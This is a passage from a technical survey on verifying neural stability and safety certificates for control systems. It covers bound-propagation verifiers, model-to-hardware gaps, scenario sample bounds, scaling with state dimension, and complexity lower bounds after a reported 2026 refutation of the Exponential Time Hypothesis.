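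For the quadrotor with the distance sensor, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million during training. Of these, 94% needed no further splitting, but the final check still examined 2.7 billion regions, at almost a million per second. Reusing the training boxes was essential, because when the verifier started from the undivided box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

Longer training offsets part of the time saved in verification. For this quadrotor, training took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the hovering quadrotor, the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, although the verified region became much larger.

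### Bounds on derivatives

In continuous time, the decrease condition contains the gradient of V, which bound propagation must also enclose. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extend α,β-CROWN to do this. The chain rule breaks the gradient calculation into simple steps, so the verifier can bound each step with lines as before. On the systems they could verify, their extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

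They also changed how they choose training samples. In their four-variable model of a pole balanced on a cart, the region of attraction they found fills less than 1% of the training box, so uniform sampling would rarely produce a state inside it. They train V to approximate a function that is below 1 inside the true region of attraction and equal to 1 outside. During training, they use the current V to estimate the region's edge and draw samples from both sides of it. They also enlarge the box to include every state that converging trajectories visit. The resulting regions have 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

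Like Chang and colleagues, they exclude a small region around the equilibrium from the proof, in their case because their V need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium.

Barrier functions with a control input need bounds on products as well, because the barrier condition multiplies the gradient of B by the system's velocity. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a standard inequality. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so

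pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

The right side has no product of two unknowns, so linear bounds on p and q give a linear bound on pq. Vertovec and colleagues use this to bound the products between layers in the gradient, and then the product of the gradient and the dynamics. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split a piece along its longest edge when the bound is inconclusive.

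For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, verification by bound propagation took 1.66 seconds on an old consumer graphics card, compared with 635 seconds for dReal. For a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, it took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The harder of two benchmarks with a control input required three million regions and took 36 minutes.

The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check does not require B to be negative at the edge of the state space. If B is positive there, a trajectory could leave the region the proof covers. The tutorial by Li and colleagues avoids this by requiring the box to contain every state where the barrier function is non-negative.

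*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits the curvature of V in advance through the choice of network architecture. If a function's second derivatives have size at most H, the error of its tangent at the centre of a region is at most Hr²/2 at distance r. Halving r reduces this bound by a factor of four, whereas a bound based only on a Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of two.

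### From the verified model to the real machine

All these proofs concern a mathematical model of the system. The pendulum model used by Yang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and changes the angle by the current speed times 0.05, which ignores acceleration during the step. At the larger torque limit, the motor alone can accelerate the pendulum at 160 radians per second squared, which would move it a further 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, in one step. The proof is correct for the model, but a real pendulum under full torque would not follow the model closely.

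A continuous-time proof avoids this error but assumes that the controller reacts instantly, whereas a digital controller holds its output constant between updates. Yang and colleagues also assume exact sensor readings, so the only uncertainties for the quadrotor are its starting state and the error in its first estimate.

Computer arithmetic causes a smaller discrepancy. The proofs treat weights and states as real numbers, but computers round after every operation. The verifier PyRAT (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024) has a mode that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding cannot make a bound wrong. This mode runs only on CPUs, while the fast verification times above depend on GPUs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a correct bound on the real-number network may fail for the deployed network,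 because the deployed network's rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations.

The model may also be a neural network fitted to data. Bound propagation handles this easily, since the dynamics are then just more layers, but the proof applies only to the fitted network. To cover the real system, an engineer can treat the model's error as a disturbance w and include it in the verification. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a suitable condition. For every state in S and every permitted w, the next state must lie in the box and satisfy

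V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) is at most v. If v ≤ κρ, then V stays at or below (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the trajectory never leaves the region. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the model's error may raise V by up to 0.1 per step. The components of w become extra inputs to the verifier, which then has more dimensions to split.

The verifier cannot determine how large w has to be, because that depends on the real system. An engineer could check the permitted range on recorded runs, but the direct test from the second section, which needs no certificate, would then give the same bound on the share of new runs that leave the region.

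When the error bound holds at every state, as it does with a correct Lipschitz constant or kernel norm, the certificate's guarantee covers every starting state in the region for an unlimited time. The guarantee has the same confidence as the error bound.

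## How cost grows with the number of state variables

A verifier had to examine 2.7 billion regions to prove that the eight-variable quadrotor in the previous section is stable, while 1,000 trajectories were enough to give a bound for another eight-variable system. These numbers differ partly because the two guarantees cover different things and partly because the second system is easy.

### Two larger systems

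Rickard and colleagues tested their compression method on a four-variable and an eight-variable system, both with 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵. The bound on the violation probability was 0.020 for four variables, 0.019 for eight, and 0.044 for the safety certificate on the two-variable benchmark, so it was largest for the smallest system. These figures come from the preprint.

The equation from the second section explains this. For these values of N and β, a compression set of one trajectory gives ε = 0.0178, and a set of two gives 0.0204. The four-variable certificate therefore depended on two trajectories, and the eight-variable ones on one or two. The certificate for the harder two-variable benchmark depended on more trajectories than these.

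The eight-variable problem is very easy. Each variable starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and a state is unsafe only if all eight variables lie between −2.2 and −1.8. This region fills one part in 214 million of the state space. With the printed equations, the first step takes the eighth variable from about 1 to about −1,439, far outside the state space, which ends at −2.2. The system is linear and all its trajectories start close together, so they follow similar paths, which is probably why one or two trajectories were enough and training took only 0.28 seconds. The direct test gave a bound of 0.011 in 2.3 seconds.

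With 10¹⁹ samples on the four-variable system, the covering method reached a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰. This is no guarantee, but it doesn't show that the certificate is wrong. Confidence rises steeply once there are enough samples. If the scenario program had 20 variables, for example, about 120 times as many samples would raise the confidence to 99%. A simulator that produces a billion samples per second would take 38,000 years to generate them.

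### What solvers report

Rickard and colleagues took the four-variable system from the software tool *Fossil 2.0*. The tool's published results cover systems with two, three and eight state variables but not four, so they include no solver time to compare with the 1,000 trajectories.

On the eight-variable safety problem in *Fossil 2.0*, seven of ten runs succeeded, taking 124 seconds on average, about three quarters of it for verification. Most of the problems with two or three variables took less than 30 seconds. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), which describes the theory behind the tool, gives an average of 52 seconds for an eight-variable safety problem, again with seven successes in ten. It also warns that SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic generally scale poorly with dimension, and suggests bound propagation as one alternative.

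The earlier paper *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) shows how verification time changes within one family of linear systems, with four, six and eight variables. The largest is the continuous-time version of Rickard and colleagues' eight-variable system. Each run started with 1,000 sampled states and needed two rounds of training and checking with the solver Z3.

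| State variables | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 s | 0.17 s |
| 6 | 75 s | 1.3 s |
| 8 | 96 s | 75 s |

Training time hardly changed, while verification time rose more than 400-fold from four to eight state variables. The average time per solver call, measured over 100 repetitions, rose less, from 0.66 to 32 seconds.

The networks for these certificates have two neurons with linear activations, so B is a linear function. A formula gives the largest rate of change of such a function on the level set B = 0 inside a ball, in any number of dimensions. The increase therefore comes from the general-purpose solver, not from the difficulty of the problem.

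The eight-variable proof also does little to establish safety. As printed, the unsafe ball lies outside the region where the solver checked the conditions. Even if that region has the stated radius of 4, a trajectory from the centre of the initial set leaves it in less than a third of a millisecond, and the certificate does not restrict where the trajectory goes after that.

### Covering a cube

Checking a certificate with samples and a Lipschitz constant requires dividing the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Samari and colleagues present certificates as a way to avoid this same growth.

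Suppose the state space is a cube with side 1, the inequality holds with margin γ at every sample, and L/γ = 20. Each sample then covers a ball of radius γ/L = 0.05. In a regular grid with a sample at the centre of each cell, the farthest states from a sample are at the cell corners. For n state variables and cells of side s, they are s√n/2 away, so s can be at most 0.1/√n. The grid therefore needs 10√n points per axis, rounded up, which gives 15² = 225 points for two variables and 29⁸, or about 5 × 10¹¹, for eight.

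| State variables | Regular grid | Fewest samples under any arrangement | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 128 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 32,000 | 33 million |
| 6 | 240 million | 12 million | 50 billion |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 billion | 10¹⁴ |

The last column uses the simple scenario formula with uniform draws, 20 optimisation variables and β = 10⁻⁵. Random sampling needs roughly 140 to 200 times as many samples as the grid, but both sample counts grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

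No arrangement of the samples avoids this growth. The balls must have a total volume of at least 1, and a ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in eight dimensions. If some state y lies farther than 0.05 from every sample, the inequality could fail there, because a function equal to −γ at every sample could rise towards y with slope L and become positive before reaching it. The recorded data would be the same, so no method that uses only these values and L could rule out such a function. A faster computer or algorithm does not help, because this is a lower bound on the number of samples.

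An engineer can still do better with more information, such as a formula for the dynamics, monotonicity or a known list of terms.

### What "dimension-free" means

The compression bound depends on the system only through the size of the compression set. To show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ that at most 1% of runs are unsafe, the direct test needs 1,146 safe runs, regardless of the size of the compression set or the number of state variables.

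For polynomial certificates, the required number of samples depends on the number of state variables through the number of coefficients. A full polynomial of degree four in n variables has (n + 4)!/(n! 4!) coefficients. The table gives the number of samples that the convex scenario formula requires for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵ when these coefficients are the only optimisation variables.

| State variables | Coefficients | Samples | Side of a cube that fills 1% of the unit cube |
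|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 5,303 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 16,303 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 210 | 44,303 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 495 | 101,303 | 0.56 |

The exact scenario bound reduces the last requirement to about 60,000 samples. The number of samples grows modestly as long as the degree stays at four. But if an eight-variable system needs a certificate of degree eight, the certificate has 12,870 coefficients and the formula requires 2.6 million samples.

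For neural certificates, adding state variables can enlarge the compression set. For example, four independent copies of the two-variable benchmark can be treated as one system with eight variables. If the certificate had to fit about 20 trajectories for each copy, with none shared between copies, the compression set would have about 80 members. With 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, the same formula would then give a bound of 0.13 instead of 0.053. Rickard and colleagues' experiments do not measure this effect because their systems differ in much more than the number of variables.

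The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets also make the cost depend on the dimension, because training checks them only at a finite set of points. In eight dimensions, a grid with ten points per axis has 100 million points in each set. Training took 0.28 seconds, so it is very unlikely to have used that many, and its points were probably much farther apart.

The last column of the table shows that the same ε allows wider violation sets as the number of state variables grows. A violation set that fills 1% of a square can be a smaller square with a tenth of the side length. In eight dimensions, a set that fills 1% of the volume can extend over more than half the range of every variable. Ruling out a violating cube of side 0.1 in eight dimensions requires ε below 10⁻⁸, which takes more than a billion samples without a failure, even for a certificate fixed in advance.

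So the number of state variables does not affect the scenario bound on the probability of failure on a new sample, but it does affect the resulting bound on how far a given state can be from one where the certificate holds.

### Why checking a network is hard

Sound verification needs no samples, but its computing time can grow exponentially too. Even the condition that V is positive on the unsafe set, which does not involve the dynamics, can be hard to check. The Subset Sum problem shows why. Given n whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a target t, we must decide whether some of the numbers add up to exactly t.

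Let the unsafe set be the cube where every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and let

V(x) = |a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − t| + Σᵢ [xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)].

A network with one hidden layer of 2n + 2 ReLU neurons can represent this function. The term in square brackets equals xᵢ when xᵢ ≤ 1/2 and 1 − xᵢ when xᵢ > 1/2, so it is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. V is therefore zero exactly when every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and the numbers with xᵢ = 1 add up to t, and it is positive everywhere else in the cube.

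If the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 10, no subset adds up to 10, so V satisfies this certificate condition. If the target is 8, the condition fails only at the state (1, 1, 0), which selects 3 and 5. Random samples would miss that state with probability one. A verifier that always gave the right answer would also solve every Subset Sum problem.

Subset Sum is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input's length. Checking V is therefore NP-hard, and no fast method exists for all networks unless P = NP, which is an open question. Robey and colleagues remark that exact Lipschitz constants are NP-hard to compute, which likewise rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP.

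NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and the number of inputs in that case grows with the size of the puzzle. If the number of state variables d is fixed, a verifier can list the network's linear pieces and check each one. A hidden layer with 40 ReLU neurons divides the state space into at most 821 pieces when d = 2, about 102,000 when d = 4 and about 100 million when d = 8. For n neurons, this maximum grows roughly like n to the power d.

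*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that no verifier can avoid an exponent that grows with d if no algorithm can find cliques much faster than exhaustive search. A clique is a group of k points in a graph that are all joined to each other, and trying every group among n points takes about n to the power k steps. The proof converts the search for a clique into a question about a ReLU network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. The paper derives a similar lower bound for deciding whether one zonotope, a polytope formed by adding line segments, lies inside another.

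### What the refuted hypothesis changes

These lower bounds rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which allows an algorithm with 2^√n steps.

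In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, with a proof formalised in Lean. Within a month, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one.

The conversion from cliques to networks is still correct, because it does not use ETH. A verifier without d in the exponent would still give a much better algorithm for cliques, but the argument from ETH that no such algorithm exists no longer holds. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow stresses that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. The lower bounds for network verification may therefore still be true, but they now need another justification, such as the assumption that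 finding cliques is as hard as it appears.

The NP-hardness results still hold, and the new algorithm offers no obvious shortcut for verification. Fortnow points out that it does not improve on the best algorithms for Subset Sum, which take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, because rewriting Subset Sum as 3-SAT adds too many variables. By the construction above, a verifier that took far fewer than 2^(n/2) steps on every network with n inputs and 2n + 2 neurons would solve Subset Sum faster than those algorithms.

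Existing solvers do not become faster either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.
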